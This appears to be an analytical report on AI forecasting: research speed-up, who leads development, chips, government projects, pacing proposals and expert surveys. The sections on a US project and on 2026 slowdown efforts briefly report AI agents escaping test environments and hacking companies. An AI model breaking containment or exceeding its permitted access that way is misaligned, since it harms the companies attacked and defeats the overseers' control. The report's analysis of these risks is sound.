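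A company could also run a trial like METR's 2025 one on its own research. It would randomly assign teams either its newest AI or last year's model, give them equal compute, and after two months have judges rate the results without knowing which model each team had used. To measure the compute bottleneck, it could hold each team's chips fixed and vary how many agents the team could run. If ten times as many agents produced three times the progress, labour would be replacing compute about as well as the Cobb-Douglas formula assumes. Both trials would slow the company's research somewhat, but the cost would be very small compared with what it spends on a large training run.

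The next year of benchmark scores will help test nostalgebraist's explanation. According to dprkay, the faster trend on METR's chart is 29 points a year. If that trend is due only to Anthropic adopting a better training method in 2025, scores should keep rising at about the same rate. If AI is improving AI, and each generation helps more than the last, the rise should accelerate, unless ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

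But the tests may not stay useful that long. Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation, with the best models already getting nearly everything right. The full title of METR's late-November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". To find out whether the gains extend beyond AI research, evaluators will need tests of open-ended work in other fields, with experts to judge the answers, and those are the slowest and most expensive tests to build.

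## Who is expected to lead

METR investigated only one company, Anthropic. How a speed-up there affects everyone else depends on how close its rivals are, and on whether a government takes over the work, slows it down or leaves it alone. Forecasters often disagree about these factors even when they agree about the technology.

*AI 2027* describes one US company leading, while Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge. In other accounts, a handful of companies stay level with each other, or the United States and China control the pace together. China and the developers who publish their models usually appear as followers, but how closely they follow affects what the leaders can do.

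### Scenarios sorted by speed and concentration

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has written five scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations develop the best systems. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) plots them roughly on those two axes. One scenario is about a rapid takeoff in which AI improves itself. The other four differ more in who leads and why. The Centre's web version, *The future of AI*, gives each scenario two endings.

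| Scenario | Who leads | Why | The two endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Nobody for long, as small and often open models spread | Good training data run out and investors lose interest | A modest but useful AI industry, or a late breakthrough that reaches criminals through open models |
| Big AI | Five American companies | They control chips, cloud services and access to customers | An economy of AI agents with some European and open alternatives, or companies strong enough to threaten governments |
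| Diplomacy | Companies under government limits | Frightening incidents push governments to cooperate | A global licensing system, or a pause that starts to break down |
| Arms race | Joint projects of state and industry in the US and China | Both governments expect AI to decide military power, and neither can check on the other | War, or an uneasy balance between blocs |

The Centre for Future Generations explains that the researchers started from nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether a single developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, and another is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Others cover powerful open models, rival state projects worth more than $10 billion, and a binding agreement that includes at least 20 countries. The nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The researchers discarded those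 that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers, and grouped the rest.

The scenarios are useful for testing a policy against different futures, but they don't show which future is likely. For example, the researchers left out worlds in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they thought these worlds were plausible but less relevant to policy. They also ruled out a clear front-runner alongside a narrow American lead, unless there was an international agreement. That makes sense if the front-runner is American, but it also rules out a future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone, which would meet both conditions.

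Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) use a similar axis in their RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They combine two kinds of development, by one leader or by many, with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts its development. They chose the eight resulting scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, and tested them in 26 interviews. All four outcomes are possible with a single leader, so knowing that development is concentrated isn't enough to predict who benefits.

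Their account of what causes concentration is more useful to a forecaster. Training that needs huge amounts of compute favours a few developers, and so do export controls on chips. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper would let many more in. Sharing research can concentrate development if a formal alliance pools the work in one project, or widen it if the work is published openly for anyone to use. Having more developers also makes the technology more likely to spread, because a trained model is a set of files that anyone can copy once a single developer publishes it.

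### How far ahead the leader is

*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors in late 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked this in February 2026 and estimated a smaller lead, of zero to two months, among the top US companies. This is one of the clearer tests of the scenario because the team had published a range in advance and the result fell outside it. But the new figure is a judgement by people outside the companies, and they didn't name the leader. A reader replied that no company was really in the lead any more because each was ahead in different areas.

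The Big AI scenario did better on this point. It has three American companies roughly level by early 2026, with two more close behind. Its explanation is that companies hire one another's top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and the researchers take their methods with them. People in this industry do often move between companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and many neolab founders also left leading companies.

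How much a two-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose two companies follow the same accelerating path, with one always two months behind, and neither learns anything from the other. Once research runs at ten times its old pace, the two-month gap contains 20 months of progress at the old pace, so the leader could have a far more capable system.

An early lead in AGI may not become permanent dominance. RAND calls a lead that reinforces itself and lasts a "decisive economic advantage". To gain one, a company would have to extend its lead faster than departing staff and copying by rivals eroded it.

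The closer race doesn't change the mechanism in *AI 2027*, but the leading company has much less time to spare. A company with a six-month lead can spend three months checking whether its newest model is safe and still be ahead, but the same checks would put a company with a two-month lead a month behind.

### Money, chips and researchers

The argument that a few large companies will lead starts with cost, because no university and few governments could match their spending. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Together, that is as much as $740 billion. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending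 to hit $725 billion* (2026).

These figures measure spending on computers, not the quality of each company's AI. Amazon spends the most, but the strongest public models come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the last two rent much of their computing power. If chips became scarce enough, a cloud company might keep more of them for its own models, but it would then lose some of its largest customers and probably the income that pays for its next data centre.

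Investors can also end the race by withholding money. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into spending more cash than their businesses bring in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). In the Plateau scenario, companies lose funding when customers don't get the transformation they were promised. Actual demand has been stronger. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the $18 billion in *AI 2027*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo's count. Its valuation was well behind the scenario's pace, at $500 billion in October 2025, a level that the leading company in *AI 2027* reaches in June.

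Chip suppliers' decisions affect who can expand during a shortage, though suppliers don't choose what anyone trains. They also give governments a way to reach every large developer at once. The Centre for Future Generations lists three bottlenecks in the supply chain: American-designed chips, factories in Taiwan, and Dutch machines that print the circuits. Memory is also scarce. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements take about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026).

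Academic researchers have mostly stopped competing to build the largest models. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. Universities still train the researchers and publish many of the ideas.

### China and open developers

Forecasters who expect China to stay behind usually cite its shortage of advanced chips. In the Big AI scenario, Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum post that checks Aschenbrenner's predictions, finds a much smaller gap in practice, with the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max about three to six months behind the best proprietary models and available at a fraction of the price. The post also judges that Aschenbrenner was wrong to predict that secret algorithms would give the United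 States a lasting advantage.

The three-to-six-month gap is relative to models that companies had released. Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included in its analysis, are better than its public ones, so the gap to the best American systems is probably longer.

Developers may also be catching up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic has called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". A developer that relies on distillation can stay close to the leader but will find it hard to overtake.

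The chip shortage should hurt China more as AI takes over research. In Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. If a Chinese company has as many good human researchers as an American rival but a third of the chips, its algorithms improve (1/3)^0.45, or about 61%, as fast. If AI does all the research at both companies, the Chinese company can also run only a third as many AI researchers, so its algorithms improve a third as fast. On these assumptions, automation nearly halves the Chinese company's relative speed. China's narrow lag today is therefore weak evidence that it would keep up during an intelligence explosion, unless it kept copying or stealing American models.

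Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model so that anyone can run and modify it. They hope thousands of people will then improve it faster than one company could. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading models. The approach looks fragile because somebody still has to pay for the original training. In the Big AI scenario, investors tell America's leading open developer that it is giving away money, and the developer ends up publishing only its smaller and older models.

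Open developers are therefore more likely to shorten another company's lead than to reach AGI first. They also make a slowdown harder to enforce, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. In the second ending of Plateau, a research group strips the safeguards from an open model, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to Willison.

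By the Centre for Future Generations' definitions, there is no clear front-runner at the end of 2026, and America's lead over China is narrow. METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, which is less than the threefold speed-up the Centre requires for automated AI research. The concentration of money resembles the Big AI scenario, but the small gap between the two countries is closer to the Arms race scenario.

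### A US government project

In *IV. The Project*, one of the essays in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He said he was mainly describing what would happen, whether or not people liked it.

Aschenbrenner expected officials to ignore the problem for years and then react all at once. He compared this to March 2020, when the United States shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. Work on the atomic bomb followed a similar course. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 at first, and the full effort began at the end of 1941. Aschenbrenner thought officials might react to AGI after an AI hacked critical systems by itself, or after Chinese spies were discovered inside the AI companies.

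Aschenbrenner's main argument was about security. He thought no private company could protect its models from a determined state, so China would steal whatever American companies built. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a similar RAND finding that keeping trained models from such attackers may be impossible without government help. Aschenbrenner also thought politicians would never leave a chief executive in sole command of what might be the most powerful weapon in the world. He doubted that competing companies would slow down for safety unless something forced them to coordinate.

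Aschenbrenner thought the project could happen without nationalisation. It might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or be a joint venture in which the companies more or less voluntarily merged their work. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended something similar, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

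*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* found no such project by mid-2026, although national security agencies were more involved than before. Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed, but something close to one of his triggers has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies. A debate about slowing down followed, but the government did not take over.

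Private money has also weakened the case for a government-led project. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to pay for trillions of dollars' worth of chips and power. By The Next Web's count, five technology companies have committed more than $3 trillion themselves, though some of that is for other things.

The closer race strengthens his argument that companies can't slow down alone, since none of them has much of a lead to give up. But it also makes the project harder to set up. The government has to merge fierce competitors or choose one and let the others keep racing, whereas it would need only one partner if one company were clearly ahead. In the Arms race scenario, the top company asks to be the only partner, but the president brings in all three leading companies.

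A project could also provoke the race it was meant to win. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see a serious danger to the United States in an all-out race to AGI, with each state expecting the winner to gain a lasting advantage. They would rather make the AI industry more resilient, drawing on ideas that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In both *AI 2027* and the Arms race scenario, China responds to American progress by merging its companies' work and trying to steal American models.

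### A coalition or an international agreement

Some proposals would have several countries lead together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs in a joint public-private project. An international agency would check each country's AI rules, and countries without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips. The plan has some leverage because the chip supply chain already runs through several American allies. But American companies can already raise the money for their largest training runs, so they have little reason to hand them to an alliance.

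The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The team calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, explains how two governments that don't trust each other could make the plan work. They would start with the chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow every new one. Finding the existing chips takes longer, but most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips this way. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed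 data centres, where the other side's inspectors could see what the chips are doing.

Existing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, keep training models in these data centres, up to a capability limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the companies stop at about the level of the best human minds and use these systems to work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about everything except the model weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

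The plan avoids the longest possible delay because the agreement might not last that long. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A country might also be training dangerous AI on the 1.5% of chips that nobody found. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But as training takes less computing power, small hidden computers may eventually be enough.

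Critics have mostly attacked the plan's politics. The news site Semafor compared it to a fairy tale and said brave leaders are even scarcer than AI chips. When its reporter asked Kokotajlo whether a more optimistic message would win more people over, he said the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion. He told Axios it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably wouldn't listen.

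A reader of the announcement asked why the US government never takes over the companies, doubting that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument. The objection is fair, because the plan depends on governments taking superintelligence seriously. Part of the answer is that inspectors would count chips and watch data centres, so who owns the companies matters less.

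For the same reason, the plan can cope with a close race between companies, though a close race between countries is more complicated. The plan assumes that China would sign partly because it is losing and would be better off with a tie enforced by both sides. If China is only three to six months behind, it has less to gain from a tie, though the United States also has less to give up. If automated research makes the chip shortage hurt China more, as in the calculation above, China's interest in a deal should grow.

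Time is a bigger problem, because the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the work started now, it would be ready between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. But by the AI Futures Project's own November forecast, top-expert-dominating AI could well exist before 2028. If that forecast is right, the governments would probably need a cruder way to slow down first, such as halting large training runs.

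### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

In the most visible move, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they were requesting the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. According to Willison, the letter had 1,324 signatories by early August, including Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever.

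The attack had also shaken Sam Altman, who said it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He later said the company might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why wanting to slow down may not be enough. Every company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But each has a reason to keep going whatever the others do, because it would pull ahead if they slowed down and avoid falling behind if they raced.

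An outside authority could change those incentives, but there is no agreement on which one it should be. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, not any one company, should determine the pace of AI development. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI laws asked the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes domestic rules that would control when anyone could develop AI above a chosen level. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30.

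In November, Amodei made the most concrete proposals of any company leader. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and give the government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

This wait is roughly as long as the lead that Lifland and Kokotajlo found, or longer, so a company that adopted it alone would probably lose first place. If all the American companies waited, they would at first stay ahead of China. But if Chinese developers kept up their pace without copying American models, one to three such waits would close a lag of three to six months. A law requiring the wait could keep American companies from overtaking each other during it, but couldn't keep Chinese developers from catching up.

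David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). That is a reasonable worry about expensive audits, which a small company would find harder to afford. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would bind the leading company first because it would be the first to have a much stronger model. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, so critics could more easily call the plan an industry's scheme than one company's.

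After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Plan A requires the two countries to let each other's inspectors into their data centres, and they have announced nothing close to that.

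The European Union has fewer leading developers but more legal power over them. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that since August 2 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents broke out of test environments and hacked other systems.

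Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers this kind of testing, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Commission can control what companies sell in Europe but not what they do with a model before selling it. That would exempt the stage that matters most in *AI 2027*, in which a company uses its unreleased models to build better ones.

Of the earlier forecasts, the Diplomacy scenario, published in July 2025, came closest to describing the role governments have now begun to play. In it, an American model causes alarm in 2026, after which companies hold back their strongest systems and governments start to cooperate. The alarm did come in 2026, but the binding pause that follows in the scenario has not. In the scenario, governments and companies unite only after a second incident in 2027.

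Aschenbrenner expected the government to build AGI, and he dismissed licensing and safety standards as a category error. So far, governments have mostly discussed measures like these. *AI 2027* was right that the US government would mainly react to events, but it gave employees little influence beyond one resignation and a leaked memo. In reality, more than 1,300 employees, including some who run the companies, signed an open letter.

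## How unlike forecasts are put side by side

*AI 2027*, *AI as Normal Technology* and the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios describe different events with different causes, so averaging them would make no sense. Researchers have instead compared forecasts by putting the same question to many people, sorting forecasts by their assumptions, or asking opponents to write down what they agree on. Each method makes forecasts easier to compare by leaving out some information.

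### Asking thousands of AI researchers

In October 2023 Katja Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took its survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI wouldn't be much more likely to answer. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025. The survey produced the dates 2047, for machines that can do every task, and 2116, for machines that can do every occupation.

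The questions' wording makes that gap harder to explain. The instructions for both were to think about "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with serving on a jury. If respondents were thinking of the priesthood, as 80,000 Hours suggests, they were disregarding these instructions. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is not peculiar to one survey.

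Grace and colleagues point to two other differences. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People answered the occupation question after estimating dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after naming a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job like surgery first may well lead people to give a later date.

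Scott Alexander, a blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains this more bluntly in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He suspects that many respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot. He compares them to people in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" than "homosexuals" serve in the military.

Changing the form of the question also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the number of years within which they thought a milestone 50% likely, while the other half gave its probability within a set number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reproduces the raw answers about machines that can do every task. The two forms should give the same date, but the first group's median answer was 20 years, while the second group's was a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

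The published dates also depend on how the team combined the answers. It fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. Suppose three people give an event a 5%, 10% and 90% chance of happening by 2050. Their average is 35%, which none of them believes. Answers about the automation of all occupations were similarly split. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, a division that a date based on the average doesn't show.

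Adamczewski prefers to merge the task and occupation answers and take the median respondent, which gives 2073. The same survey can therefore produce a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. He found evidence that people have cited 2047 far more often than 2116.

Survey respondents also read an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 20% chance that progress would be dramatically faster two years after machines could do every task. The periods differ, so the answers don't strictly conflict. Still, people seem to find the argument more convincing when they read it than when they have to make a prediction from it.

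In an earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), respondents imagined that the past decade had seen only half as much of each of five inputs to AI progress. They thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI most, and halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress least. This mildly supports the view that chips will limit automated research. But the differences were modest, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that the team suspected some had misunderstood the question. When respondents named jobs that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose computing and mathematics, which is almost the reverse of the order in *AI 2027*.

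Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts lists the results only as "coming soon". In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The most familiar figure for what AI researchers expect therefore dates from before the public could use reasoning models.

### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is more up to date. Since June 2025 it has regularly surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, such as world politics). Each wave has its own topic. One of the latest, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, includes a question on when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

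The experts appear to answer more carefully than people who rush through a survey. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three waves and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

LEAP can also show whether individuals change their minds. Only about 6% of those who answered Grace's 2022 survey had also answered the 2016 one, so a change in results between the two could partly reflect who replied. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

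In the spring 2026 wave, the experts' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

A survey wave on AI research in late 2025 had found the opposite tendency. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, but where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. The questions differed, so this may mean little. But superforecasters also raised their impact ratings more than experts did, which suggests that they respond faster to news.

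The experts' two dates imply a gap of 20 years between AI that can handle a full day's software work and AGI. On Kokotajlo's figures from early 2026, going from an eight-hour time horizon to a one-year horizon, which he thought enough for an automated coder, takes about eight doublings of four months each, or less than three years. An automated coder is a much lower bar than LEAP's version of AGI, but most of the panel evidently doesn't expect automated research to lead quickly from there to AGI.

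LEAP asks its panellists for the chance that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. This wording gives the Forecasting Research Institute a way to settle the question, but panellists then have to predict each other's opinions as well as the technology.

The Institute itself once missed this distinction. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and doing years of research in days. But the experts had forecast what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events best matched that scenario. An expert who was sure progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The Institute corrected its report after a reader complained.

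The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the wording. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in an earlier open forecasting survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. People who volunteer for such a survey are probably unusually interested in rapid progress. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although Sarma and colleagues note that the site's test is easier to meet than many definitions. An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), put AI that could do most human professions at 2040–2050.

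| Who answered | When | What AI must be able to do | Date of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey | 2012–13 | Most human professions | 2040–2050 |
| AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' surveys | 2016 | Every task | 2061 |
| The same survey, mostly new people | 2022 | Every task | 2060 |
| The same survey, at more venues | 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
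| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | Pass the site's own tests | About 2033 |

According to a joke called Platt's Law, powerful AI is always about 30 years away. Alexander says this distance is appealing because it is too far off for anyone to ask which current research will get there, but close enough to be interesting. The 2023 researchers and LEAP's 2026 experts both put their milestones 24 years ahead. This could be a coincidence, since their definitions differ, but AI improved enormously in those three years, and forecasts based on the remaining work should have predicted a shorter wait in 2026.

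Even a perfectly worded survey would lose most of the reasoning behind the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found deep disagreements among panellists who made similar predictions. Some thought that high company valuations and rapid data-centre construction were signs of a bubble, while others thought AI agents would bring companies far more revenue without many more staff. The two groups should react in opposite ways if construction speeds up, but the median doesn't show their disagreement.

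### RAND's archetypes and cruxes

A date alone doesn't show whether a forecaster thinks AGI needs a new idea or thinks companies will have it soon but take decades to put it to use. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues therefore sort forecasters by their answers to three questions, which they call cruxes. The capability crux is whether scaling up current methods is enough for AGI. The diffusion crux is how quickly such AI would transform the economy. The takeoff crux is how quickly AI would keep improving after it matched people at key cognitive tasks. They derive three archetypes from combinations of answers and divide one of them in two.

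| Archetype | Capability | Diffusion | Takeoff | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Current methods are enough, with small improvements | Probably fast | AI research shortens it | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling helps, but AGI needs some new methods | Uncertain | Gradual | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning has fundamental limits | No set view | Too early to ask | 2050s or later |
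| Economic sceptic | May advance fast | Slow | May happen in labs without reaching the economy | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

RAND uses Dario Amodei as its example of a scaling maximalist because he expects AI that is good at coding and research to build the next generation of AI. He fits the diffusion column less well, because his forecast for biology takes into account slow experiments, laws and institutions. He is much more optimistic than Kapoor and Narayanan but accepts part of their argument.

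Yann LeCun is RAND's main example of a paradigm shift advocate, but it is hard to tell which end he belongs to. Sarma and colleagues cite the same 2022 paper of his at both ends. They list his proposed JEPA design among the new methods that might bridge the gap, and his complaint that language models lack world models among the fundamental objections. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. The classification matters because RAND's advice for the nearer end is to build capacity steadily, while its advice for the sceptical end includes not preparing too much.

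The scheme also fits *AI 2027* poorly, although RAND calls the paper the most detailed public statement of scaling maximalism. RAND describes scaling maximalists as treating better algorithms as incidental compared with more compute. But *AI 2027* attributes about half of past progress to algorithms, and its plot depends on new methods that AI helps to find. A better name for its position would mention automated research.

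Takeoff is hard to classify because people measure it differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls months or years "moderate" and minutes or days "fast". The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles in a single year. In *AI 2027*, takeoff lasts less than a year and happens mostly inside one company. It is therefore moderate by Bostrom's measure but fast by Christiano's, since there is too little time for a four-year doubling first.

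RAND acknowledges that economic scepticism is a separate dimension from the other two archetypes. It also describes the archetypes as ideal types and accepts that many people hold mixed views. Two answers on capability, two on diffusion and three on takeoff (gradual, rapid or limited by persistent bottlenecks) give twelve possible combinations, but the table has four rows. Epoch AI's view that broad automation will transform the economy quickly, without research necessarily being automated first, doesn't fit any of those rows.

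The cruxes are more useful than the archetypes because each gives forecasters something to measure. Sarma and colleagues propose that forecasters with long timelines should reconsider them if AI can complete multi-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second test still needs a definition, since AI could write nearly all the code without choosing any experiments.

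An ordinary question about the date of AGI mixes disagreements about how soon a development will happen with disagreements about its consequences. Conditional questions can separate them. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) gave eight experts and ten superforecasters several hypothetical situations and asked how much AI progress would then accelerate. People who give different answers about the same situation disagree about its consequences, while those who give the same answer but have different timelines probably disagree about how soon it will happen.

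### What two opposing camps agreed on

Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team tried to find their disagreements themselves. In summer 2025 the AI Futures Project had criticised six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims, including that people can control AI without aligning it. That July, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

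The outcome was a joint statement in November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025). It lists eleven points of agreement. Many of them depend on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people.

Both camps agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade, it would not be normal at all. They thought AI might outscore human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected AI to be at least as important as the internet.

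The two camps agreed more broadly on policy. Both wanted outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry. They opposed giving current AI systems control of critical infrastructure, and they thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. A government can adopt these measures without deciding which camp is right.

Some of the agreement is weaker than it looks. Strong AGI is defined as at least as good as the best people at adapting to new work, so it could hardly be a normal technology if it arrived soon. In the statement, the camps agree only that AI will "possibly" saturate the benchmarks, and they disagree about what that would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The *AI 2027* team treats some of the same benchmarks as important evidence of how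 close AI is to automating AI research.

The main remaining difference was over how AI could become strong AGI. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would accelerate dramatically once AI fully automated AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a company can't build strong AGI in the lab, because the system would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. Their view links capability and diffusion, which RAND treats as separate questions, because they see slow diffusion as one of the things that slows capability.

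The two camps no longer share one of these predictions. In November 2025 both thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Thomas Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. A year later Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, a similar target, would arrive before 2028. The camps now have the near-term disagreement that participants couldn't find at the workshop, and 2027 should provide much better evidence about who is right than 2025 could.

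### Whether debate changes forecasts

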